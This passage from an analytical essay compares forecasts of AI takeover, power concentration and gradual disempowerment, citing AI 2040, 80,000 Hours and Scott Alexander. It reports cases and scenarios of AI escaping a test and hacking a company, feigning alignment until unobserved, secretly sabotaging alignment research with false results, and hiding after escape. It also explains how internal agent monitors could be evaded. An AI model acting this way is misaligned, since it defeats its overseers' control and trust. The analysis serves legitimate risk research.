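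The other plans in *AI 2040* give a clearer judgment of the *AI 2027* endings. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide written with the help of AI, explains that Plan D leads into the race ending and Plan C into the slowdown ending. The guide is a secondhand source, but it quotes *AI 2040* as calling Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". *AI 2040* argues that a few months are not enough, because the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Its main reason for not recommending the slowdown ending is therefore the risk that alignment fails, rather than what the committee might do if alignment succeeds.

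Estimates of the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C vary widely. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. Readers who accept the whole account of how a slowdown would go may therefore still have little idea how likely it is to work.

### Loss of control first, concentration of power second

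Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that trying to build superintelligence creates five big problems. In order of concern, they are loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals or small rogue states.

He ranks loss of control first because he doesn't think anyone can fully control AI now, and he expects this to get worse if the race continues. People would depend on smarter systems to explain research they couldn't follow, and the newest system might use a design that another AI had invented the week before. Some failures would also stay hidden, because an AI that knew it was misaligned could behave well until it no longer had to. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. He cited a July 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company, as an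 early and much less ambitious failure of the same kind.

Some of his colleagues are more hopeful about this problem, as the figures for Plan C show. Kokotajlo thinks alignment can probably be solved in a decade or so if trustworthy human-level AIs do much of the research, but he doubts that anyone will have that long.

Kokotajlo's second worry is concentration of power. One to three companies could have superintelligence while they take over most of the world's jobs, and a very small group would choose the AI's values in secret. He sees a struggle already beginning between the leaders of AI companies and the US government over who will give the orders, and he thinks it would be dangerous for either side to win.

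One of the three examples he gave when asked was that a company could influence elections, since many voters will soon get their news through AI or ask AI to explain it. He mentioned an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, advised people choosing between a job they would enjoy more and one that paid better. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. The difference was not huge, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic put the bias there. But a similar bias about a candidate, repeated in millions of conversations, could change an election result without anyone being able to prove it.

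His other two examples are money, which already buys influence in a democracy, and robot armies that could carry out a coup. Kokotajlo said AI was still very far from being able to command such an army, though he thought that could change within a couple of years on the current path.

Gradual disempowerment, the third route to catastrophe, isn't on the list by name, but part of it appears under jobs, which Kokotajlo ranks fourth. He argues that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are only "mouths to feed", the same incentive that *The Intelligence Curse* describes.

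In mid-2026 Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, still ranked AI takeover as his first concern. A danger can rank high on a list of concerns because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because nobody is dealing with it, and Kokotajlo gave no probability for concentration of power when he went through his list. Still, his ranking is good evidence that the best-known forecasters of AI takeover had not come to see it as a smaller danger than concentration of power.

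### How Plan A would spread power

Plan A says that much of it was designed to prevent extreme concentration of power. Its most important measure for this is a ban on the intelligence explosion, because at an ordinary pace of progress a six-month lead is not enough to take over the world and rivals have time to catch up. Plan A expects that by the time AI matches top human experts, companies in several countries will have it, so nobody would command the only powerful army of AIs.

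The plan also requires AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo compares this to a list of ingredients on food. If a company claimed that its AI was honest and harmless, outsiders could look at the training and judge for themselves. It would be much harder to give a model a secret loyalty if rival companies, academics and foreign governments could all inspect the process. The same records would help alignment researchers, so publishing them would reduce both of his top two dangers.

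His co-authors were less sure that so much openness was necessary, and some thought a more ordinary form of auditing would be enough. Kokotajlo doesn't trust auditors who see only part of the evidence and can't discuss it with anyone, partly because the company or its government might corrupt them. He admitted that this openness was probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. AI companies regard their training methods as their most valuable secrets, and he expects them to publish only if governments force them to.

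Several smaller measures are meant to help ordinary people keep some influence. Governments would charge for permits to use computing power and robots and pay the money out as a citizens' dividend. Honest AI advisers would help voters notice when they were losing power, and governments could ban AI designed to be extremely persuasive. Voters in the scenario also use reliable lie detectors to question politicians. Kokotajlo acknowledged that a ruler could use the detectors to purge officials who might expose him. Kokotajlo would still rather let many companies develop the detectors than ban them and risk leaving them to a secret military project.

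The dividend depends on extraordinary economic growth. Hamamoto reports that it starts at 45,000 dollars a year for each American adult in 2032 and reaches about a million by 2035, in a scenario where the economy grows by about 50 per cent in a single year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario includes growth like that. If he is right, people may also lose their jobs more slowly, so the dividend wouldn't need to be so large. Slower growth would be a serious problem only if the jobs disappeared anyway.

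The income also spreads economic power much more evenly within the US than across the world. In the scenario, people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032. Kokotajlo said the unequal dividend was a prediction of what politicians would accept, and that he would like it to be equal in the long run. Hamamoto reports that the US gets 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20, and other countries share the remaining 45. Power would be much less concentrated than in a world run by one company, but two governments would still control more than half of the computing power and robots.

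Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that Plan A gives those two governments a great deal of power over AI, which a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed, saying that each country would regulate its own industry, without a global regulator, and that everyone could see what the others were doing. He also said that transparency alone would not be enough to stop such a president. He claimed only that Plan A does better than the racing plans, not that power would be less concentrated than it is today. His claim is easy to accept, since the racing plans all allow one country or company to get far ahead. He thought Plan S might do better still.

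Transparency lets people see that a president is training robots to obey only him, but they still need a way to stop him, and there may be no human soldiers left to refuse his orders. Plan A's better protection is that other countries would have AI of similar strength and could punish him for breaking the deal.

The title of Davidson's critique of the plan, *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder*, fits a danger that Kokotajlo acknowledges. The world keeps building data centres while the deal holds, so there might be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power if it collapsed. The race would then restart and go much faster than if nobody had agreed to slow down. To prevent this, the plan would make countries able to destroy each other's new data centres. It suggests that the US build its own in Mongolia and that China build in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting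 a world war. This is one of the harder parts of the plan to rely on, because rival governments would have to carry out the destruction in the middle of a crisis.

Even the story's best ending involves giving up control. Alexander explains that once researchers have fully aligned AI, around 2040, governments give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that it can refuse if someone attempts a coup. Human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Hamamoto adds that people would eventually be unable to shut the AIs down even if they wanted to. This would permanently protect people from would-be dictators if the alignment is as good as the authors hope. Otherwise, governments will have arranged a misaligned takeover, which would look very similar to the good outcome on the day of the handover.

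### The odds attached to Plan A

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors' estimates of the chance of something like Plan A happening ranged from about 5 to 20 per cent. Hamamoto gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent from a written supplement to the scenario. Both ranges show that the authors expect governments to do something else.

Kokotajlo also put the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15 per cent even if governments do adopt Plan A, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. This figure is hard to reconcile with the supplement, which according to Hamamoto gives Plan A a 70 to 81 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover. That leaves a risk of 19 to 30 per cent from takeover alone. Kokotajlo may have been remembering a different number, or he may think some takeovers would be less than total catastrophes. He did warn that different authors had different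 answers.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, also estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces his figures for avoiding a misaligned takeover and for reaching a great future. The difference between the two is roughly the probability that AI doesn't take over but the future still falls short of great.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Misaligned takeover | Great future | Neither |
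|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| C: the leading company slows itself down | 10–20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The last column is approximate, because Lifland's figures are medians and he calls them rough guesses. It could include dictatorships, wars and societies that are merely disappointing, so it isn't an estimate of power concentration.

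Even so, the table shows how a better policy can change the risk split. Misaligned takeover makes up 75 of the 90 percentage points that fall short of a great future under Plan D (83 per cent), but 28 of 58 under Plan A (48 per cent). The "neither" column doubles from 15 to 30 points because fewer futures end in misaligned takeover, which leaves more in which other problems can occur. If there is no misaligned takeover, the chance of a great future is 58 per cent under Plan A (42 out of 72) and 40 per cent under Plan D (10 out of 25), so the doubling doesn't mean that Plan A makes dictatorship more likely once AI is under control.

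The same figures help explain Kokotajlo's statement that loss of control is more likely than not, which assumes that the present race continues. Hamamoto reports that he gives Plan D a 30 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of ending in misaligned takeover. Plan D alone would therefore contribute 27 percentage points to his overall estimate, and the other plans would add more.

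He thinks Plan A itself would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI they wrongly believe is safe, probably in the early years, when they have the least experience. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. A successful coup is not one of his two most likely failures, which fits his ranking of the dangers.

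### What a scenario can show about probability

Kokotajlo's team has also tested its stories in about 100 war games, in which people play presidents, chief executives and the AIs. Most games begin a few months before AI research is fully automated and cover about a year. Typically the humans compete, let the AIs improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more, until the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. In three or four games, most of the world had agreed to shut down AI progress, but a secret government project was carrying on with a few smuggled chips and an escaped AI was hiding on laptops.

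Counting the games' results would not give a reliable forecast, because the balance between the two dangers depends largely on whether the person playing the AI decides to make it misaligned. If it is misaligned, the game often ends in an AI takeover, and if not, the players usually have to deal with concentrated power instead. The games also resemble *AI 2027* partly because *AI 2027* drew on some of them.

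About ten games have started with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, though Kokotajlo remembered some that went badly. In roughly two, governments limited computing power without learning what companies were using it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new US administration let the race restart, and misaligned AI took over. In another, alignment worked but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Three failures in ten games would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, even if the games were random samples of the real future.

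The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, produced five scenarios with ten endings between them, distinguished partly by how centralised AI development is. *AI 2027* predicts that power would become concentrated, whereas CFG varied the degree of centralisation from the start so that readers could compare the consequences. CFG's set is therefore better for seeing what concentration changes, but it can't show how likely concentration is, because the endings in a set of scenarios can't be assumed to be equally likely.

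The appearance of the same danger in two sets of scenarios is also weak evidence for it, because writers who read one another's work tend to imagine similar futures. CFG relied on its own staff and outside experts, but it also sought informal feedback from people working on other scenarios, including *AI 2027*.

Scenarios are a good way to test whether a predicted danger is coherent. *AI 2040* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed, and forecasts of disaster can fail in the same way. A scenario that passes this test gives a reader some reason to raise an estimate that was low only because she couldn't see how the danger might arise. But the details that make a scenario convincing also make it less likely to come true exactly as written, because any of them could turn out differently. After reading about the OpenBrain committee,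 a forecaster who had put the probability of permanent dictatorship at zero should probably reconsider, while one who had already put it at 5 per cent has mostly learned one way it could happen.

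## Priority rankings and probability figures since 2024

Kokotajlo ranked his worries about AI without giving most of them a probability. 80,000 Hours publishes a similar ranking of the problems that most need more people working on them. It now lists misaligned takeover, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment separately. Their order depends on much more than how likely each one is, so it is not a forecast.

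### From one entry to three

The charity 80,000 Hours had ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" as its top problem since 2016, and its article on the subject was mostly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Dictatorship ranked lower, as an "emerging challenge" called "risks of stable totalitarianism". In June 2025, the charity's *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new profile of AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of the list, which covered similar risks to the totalitarianism entry. The charity wanted to concentrate on the scenarios it thought most urgent, and to include small groups that gain dangerous amounts of control without running what people would normally call a totalitarian state.

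80,000 Hours narrowed its main article on AI in the same year. Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that the new article replaced one from 2022, which had treated misaligned power-seeking as the main danger but not the only one. Rose Hadshar, who had co-written the coups report, wrote the profile of extreme power concentration, and 80,000 Hours released a narration of it that December. The charity's profile of gradual disempowerment is a short summary of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues.

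80,000 Hours currently ranks power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in that order in January. Gradual disempowerment has no separate rank. In the March 2026 version of the list, 80,000 Hours put it in a group of five emerging challenges that also included the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. In September, 80,000 Hours still called power-seeking AI its top-rated problem.

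Extreme power concentration has risen from an emerging challenge to second place, while misaligned takeover has not fallen. Some of the change only reflects how the charity organises its material. The 2025 update also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, which does not imply that nuclear war had become less likely, and removed three entries about improving the world's general ability to solve problems. The charity had decided in April 2025 to focus on helping the world through the arrival of AI that can do most human work, which naturally led to more entries about AI.

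### How a problem can rise without becoming likelier

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people and how little money are already devoted to the problem) and solvability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The probability of an outcome affects only scale, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be.

80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration very neglected. As of September 2025, it knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and could find only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. Preventing engineered pandemics, which the charity also considers neglected, receives between $1 billion and $2 billion a year.

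According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and a 2025 analysis counted 1,100. Suppose all of them worked on misaligned takeover, 40 people worked on power concentration in both years, and the good an extra person does is inversely proportional to the size of the field. Suppose also that a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 10 per cent chance and power concentration a 1 per cent chance, and thinks them equally bad and equally solvable.

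| | Probability, both years | People in 2022 | Value of one more person in 2022 | People in 2025 | Value of one more person in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 300 | 33 | 1,100 | 9 |
| Power concentration | 1% | 40 | 25 | 40 | 25 |

The values are the probability in percentage points divided by the number of people, times 1,000. In 2022 she would advise a newcomer to work on misaligned takeover, but by 2025 she would recommend power concentration. She still thinks misaligned takeover is ten times as likely as power concentration. The ranking changed because other people followed her original advice.

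80,000 Hours says that its top problems will tend to be unusual ones, and that "we'd need to derank them" if working on them became common sense. A successful campaign to interest people in power concentration could therefore lower the problem's rank even if the danger stayed the same.

The same reasoning makes it more striking that misaligned takeover still ranks first. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks from AI. If the calculation above were applied strictly, misaligned takeover would have to be about 25 times as important as power concentration, in scale and solvability combined, just to rank equally. I doubt the charity believes anything so precise.

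Its staff call comparing global problems "very messy and uncertain" and are fairly sure that the exact order is wrong somewhere. But the ranking suggests that they still see misaligned takeover as the larger problem, since the other problem's neglect counts heavily in its favour. The same guide calls losing control of advanced AI "perhaps the greatest risk of all".

When the charity added power grabs to its list of problems in 2025, it said it was unsure how likely or severe they could be. It thought they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover because they were neglected. It also said the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

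The new rank is also not independent of the earlier research. 80,000 Hours relies on advice from Forethought, which published the coups report and employs Hadshar, and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), its largest funder. Asking specialists to write about their field is not improper, but the report, the profile and the ranking largely reflect one group's judgement that power concentration is a serious danger, rather than three separate judgements.

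### How power might concentrate

Hadshar's profile describes three processes: power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she worries most about combinations of them. In one scenario she describes, the United States still holds elections, but political parties choose their candidates with AI systems that favour the technology companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the most generous handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and most people go along because they are getting richer.

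The power grabs include the coups that the 2025 report described. In the most speculative version, somebody with an enormous lead in AI would not need an army to begin with, because they might persuade other people to hand over power.

The economic route could be entirely legal. No country currently earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A country or company that controlled the best AI might outgrow everyone else put together. For example, if a country already produced 60 per cent of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 99 per cent after about 18 years. Hadshar says this would be difficult because the country would need more than half of world output at the start, would have to give up some of the gains from trade, and would have to keep its technology from spreading for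 the whole period. Its leaders would also set a dangerous precedent for factions at home, who might try to outgrow them in turn. A leader in AI might instead claim resources in space before anyone else could get there, though it's unclear whether rivals could catch up with faster spacecraft or take the resources by force.

Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three. It could be deliberate, for example if a company used AI to lobby each legislator individually and offered help at the next election. It could also happen because events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her article, Hadshar says she found surprisingly little analysis of how this would work. She thinks it might matter a great deal, because people who can't tell that power is concentrating won't try to stop it.

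This also weakens the most reassuring argument against the scenario, that almost everyone would lose from it, including most of today's powerful people. Hadshar accepts that powerful people would fight hard to keep their positions if they could see what was happening. The profile's other reasons for doubt don't depend on how well people understand events. AI might never become good enough at research to set off an intelligence explosion, or the explosion might be small, and then no developer would keep a large lead. Consumers might have access to nearly the best models, which would even out differences between people. Governments and companies would give AI less to do if it seemed untrustworthy.

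Attempts to prevent power concentration could also make it worse. Publicising the methods might inspire someone to use them, and people who expect their rivals to seize power might try to do it first. Stricter government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by a chief executive harder but a coup by officials easier. For these reasons the charity advises most people to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, even though it ranks the problem as the second most pressing in the world.

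Hadshar says the experts she consulted disagree about which of the three processes matters most, whether a chief executive or a head of state is more likely to be responsible, and whether rule by a thousand people would count as extreme concentration. It would be hard to estimate a useful probability while specialists disagree about what the danger includes, and she gives none in the profile. She calls some of the underlying processes "decently likely" and the probability of extreme concentration "high enough to be very concerning".

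### The old numbers behind the top rank

80,000 Hours is no more precise about the probability of misaligned takeover. It says it is "very uncertain" and cites other people's estimates, all from 2021 to 2023.

| Estimate cited by 80,000 Hours | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
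| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters consulted by Carlsmith, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace, 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1 per cent after working as a team and arguing about the details, so they did change their minds about the same outcome. But this happened before 2024, and they came to consider misaligned takeover more likely rather than less.

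The charity adds that powerful AI now seems much closer than it did at the time of these surveys. It says this probably raises the risk, because there may be less time to prepare, but doesn't say by how much. According to a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the charity estimated in 2017 that there was a 1 to 10 per cent chance of "a severe, even existential" catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years. Without a newer comparable figure, we can't tell from its rankings whether its overall estimate has gone up or down.

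The charity is again "very uncertain" about gradual disempowerment, partly because it finds the danger hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from the question of whether digital minds matter morally. Some people would not call it a catastrophe if AI systems eventually replaced humanity but had worthwhile lives of their own, so their estimate of the risk would depend on a theory of consciousness as well as a forecast.

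### Scott Alexander's split

In June 2026, Scott Alexander published numerical estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* concerning a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives no deadline for this point, but in the scenario he considers most likely, it comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

Alexander gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a further 30 per cent chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned or aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might intervene before superintelligence.

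If AIs that want to eliminate humanity always succeed, the second danger applies to the remaining 80 per cent of futures and adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 0.3), which brings his total to 44 per cent. But he gives his "p(doom)", slang for a personal estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, as 20 per cent. Comparing that figure with another writer's estimate for every kind of permanent ruin would understate his total by more than half.

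Alexander's total is very close to Christiano's from 2023. Christiano gave AI takeover 22 of his 46 percentage points for a ruined future, and Alexander gives 20 of his 44 to AIs that want humanity gone. The categories don't match exactly, because Christiano's takeovers include some that most people survive, while Alexander puts partial misalignment in his second group. If partial misalignment also counted as takeover, misalignment would make up a larger share of Alexander's total than of Christiano's. These figures are not evidence that human dictatorship's share of the risk has grown.

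Alexander's 24 points also can't be broken down to give a figure for dictatorship. It could be anything up to 24, but his comments suggest it is well below that. He has tried to imagine a chief executive secretly making a company's AI loyal to himself and can't make the story work, because members of the alignment and security teams would have to join the conspiracy. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to murder his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. A government plot seems scarier to him, though he thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

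The hospital comparison works well for a company staffed by people. It is much less reassuring about a company that has automated most of its research and security, the situation that worries Davidson and Hadshar, because the head of such a company would need far fewer accomplices. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for secret loyalties that somebody has to insert early, while human colleagues are still checking the work.

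Alexander's 20 per cent estimate for misalignment depends on AI helping to solve the problem. He expects companies to have AI researchers as good as the best humans before they have AI that could take over, and companies could run millions of copies of these researchers. If the AI researchers were misaligned, they might sabotage the work. But they would want their successors to share their goals, so they would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving people false results. Alexander thinks people would have a fair chance of catching this, for instance by playing some AIs off against others.

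If companies made only the effort that ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would raise his estimate for misaligned takeover from 20 per cent to 50. With the conditional 30 per cent unchanged, the other dangers would account for 15 points (0.5 × 0.3) out of a total of 65, or 23 per cent, compared with 24 out of 44, or 55 per cent, at the present level of effort. As in Lifland's figures for Plan A, their share grows as misaligned takeover becomes less likely.

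### Looking for a change of mind

Few other estimates separate the routes as clearly as Alexander's. Critch's 50 per cent and Davidson's rough ratio both concern gradual disempowerment, and the estimates attached to Plan A include no separate figure for dictatorship.

| Source | Outcome | Conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Companies make their current effort on safety | 20% |
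| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | Humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way | Those AIs have not eliminated humanity | 30% |
| Critch, 2024 | A danger like gradual disempowerment | As quoted in the 2025 paper | 50% |
| Davidson, notes on the 2025 paper | All humans are disempowered | Developers have solved alignment | A tenth as likely as power concentration, or as a catastrophe from misalignment |

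None of these estimates can show that a forecaster moved probability from misaligned takeover to the other routes. That would require two splits by the same person, one from before 2024 and one from after, with the same outcomes and conditions. Christiano's detailed split dates from 2023, and Alexander's and Davidson's came later. Because these are different people answering different questions, even a large difference between their estimates wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

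Alexander mentions an earlier figure of his own, also 20 per cent. He gave it before he thought an international pause in AI development was realistic, and he now puts the chance of a well-designed one at 40 per cent. If a pause removed the danger completely, his estimate ought to fall to 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.6). He leaves it at 20 because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and because pauses are more likely in worlds that were going to be fairly safe anyway. He suspects that his real number is a few points lower, but he rounds it because he says people get annoyed by figures like 18 per cent. A published estimate can therefore stay the same while the beliefs behind it change slightly. He gives no earlier figure for dictatorship.

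Some people have changed their emphasis without giving numbers. A Coefficient Giving staff member who helps allocate funding commented on Hadshar's post that power concentration seemed to be a risk "equal or greater" than AI takeover. The commenter wasn't sure that the community's historical focus on misalignment had held up, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027. The comparison with AI takeover could be about probability, severity or both.

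The most direct test would be to repeat the survey by Clarke and colleagues with the same wording and, as far as possible, the same people. It would need one extra question to distinguish the risk from oligarchs from the risk from terrorists.

### Why some people still put nearly everything on misalignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the probability of doom was already above 90 per cent in 2023, has not joined the shift in concern towards human dictatorship. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. They say a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly want something other than human welfare, and would be able to take the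 resources that people need to live.

The word "anyone" in the title affects how the risk is divided between misaligned takeover and power concentration. If nobody can make a superintelligence obey, a would-be dictator who builds one dies with everybody else. Suppose a forecaster is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would end in misaligned takeover. Even if she thinks every remaining future would end in a permanent dictatorship, power concentration can account for only 5 points of her total. She could deeply distrust politicians and chief executives and still consider them a minor part of the danger.

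80,000 Hours accepts much of the same argument in a weaker form. It calls the case for extreme risk "strong but not decisive" and takes seriously the possibility that developers will solve the problem as a normal part of making AI useful. Its view therefore allows for futures in which a human dictatorship could last.

A dictatorship may also arise before superintelligence. When a commenter proposed banning superintelligence as the best protection against power concentration, Hadshar replied that less advanced AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and keep their estimate, because a dictator who then built superintelligence would lose control of it too, but their position is harder to maintain if the dictator is prudent enough not to build it.

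Others give little weight to dictatorship because they don't expect it to be so bad. Alexander thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, because a completely secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. Alexander also argues that people who left for distant stars would be beyond the ruler's reach. A commenter on Hadshar's post considers a similar argument decisive. The commenter reasons that even a selfish ruler can enjoy only so many palaces, so one who controlled whole galaxies would devote most of them to whatever altruistic aims he had.

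This argument assumes that the ruler has ordinary desires, but people who seize countries are not a random sample. 80,000 Hours points out that spite and fanatical ideologies would remain even if a ruler no longer had any rational motive for repression. A well-meaning ruler could also do great harm by making his own moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians might have done if they had been able to. Altruism would not prevent this, since he would devote the galaxies to his altruistic aims even if they were mistaken.

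## Events and experiments that could have moved the estimates

Nobody has published comparable earlier and later estimates that show a forecaster moving probability from misaligned takeover to power concentration or gradual disempowerment. But it is still possible to work out which way the many events and experiments since 2024 should have moved a careful forecaster. If most of them pointed towards dictatorship, a change of mind would be easy to justify even though nobody recorded one.

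### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 20 per cent chance. An AI system then does something she thought had a 60 per cent chance of happening if a takeover was coming and a 30 per cent chance if not, so the ratio is 2. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are heading for a takeover. The event happens in 12 of those and in 24 of the other 80, which makes 36 in total. Her new estimate is therefore 12 out of 36, or 33 per cent.

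The same observation can change the estimates for more than one route. In the table below, a hypothetical forecaster starts with 12 per cent for misaligned takeover and 4 per cent for each other route. Each later row shows her estimates after a single observation that is twice as likely in futures that follow the named routes as in all other futures.

| Observation favours | Misaligned takeover | Extreme power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Total | Share from power concentration |
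|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 12% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Misaligned takeover | 21.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 28.6% | 13% |
| Power concentration | 11.5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 33% |
| Both of these | 20.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 31.0% | 22% |

If evidence raises the probabilities of misaligned takeover and power concentration by the same factor, misaligned takeover remains three times as likely, even though the future now looks much more dangerous.

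Nobody can measure these ratios, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 essay, argues that estimates of existential risk have no validated method behind them and are no more rigorous now than in 2024. The same criticism applies to any ratio a forecaster chooses, including the invented ones here. But people can often agree on whether an observation should raise or lower an estimate, and roughly how strong the evidence is, even if they would never agree on a number.

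### Access to the strongest systems

Davidson and colleagues thought a coup would become more likely if a few people had far better AI than everyone else. In September 2026, something like that gap began to appear in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later extend them to more people doing defensive work.

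This fits the coups report's prediction that access would narrow as models became more dangerous. But it is very weak evidence that anyone will abuse the access, because a company with no interest in power would do much the same to keep the model away from criminals. If a forecaster thinks such a restriction is 95 per cent likely if a coup is coming and 90 per cent likely if not, her estimate of the chance of a coup should rise from 5 per cent to only about 5.3 per cent.

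The restriction would be more worrying if it lasted for years or if senior staff could get round it. OpenAI's announcement covers malicious users and a model that exceeds its instructions, but not an executive who wants the unrestricted version for himself, one of the cases Davidson and colleagues want companies to guard against.

Later that month, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the results or can impose penalties. A board is a weak check on a chief executive who controls what it learns, which is a small reason to expect fewer obstacles to a coup led from inside a company.

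### AI that does AI research

Davidson and colleagues expect one developer to pull far ahead mainly because AI may speed up AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI either led or collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

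The company is assessing itself here, and an outside reviewer criticised an earlier self-assessment. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey about how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. The newer index uses internal messages and documents, so it should avoid some of these problems.

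METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, so a rise to 26 per cent may matter even though humans are still supervising. Models have also improved on public tests of research ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

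All this should raise a forecaster's estimates for both coups and misaligned takeover, since both need AI far more capable than people. It belongs in the last row of the table because it suggests more danger overall without favouring coups over misaligned takeover.

Automation could also leave fewer colleagues to notice a secret loyalty, which is the weakness in Alexander's hospital comparison. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Humans receive the 50 or so that the system ranks highest, so they may well be reviewing the right ones. But a plotter with enough authority to alter the monitors could avoid much of this checking. He would still have to get past the researchers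 who direct or supervise the work, which is probably the larger obstacle for now.

### How close the leading companies are

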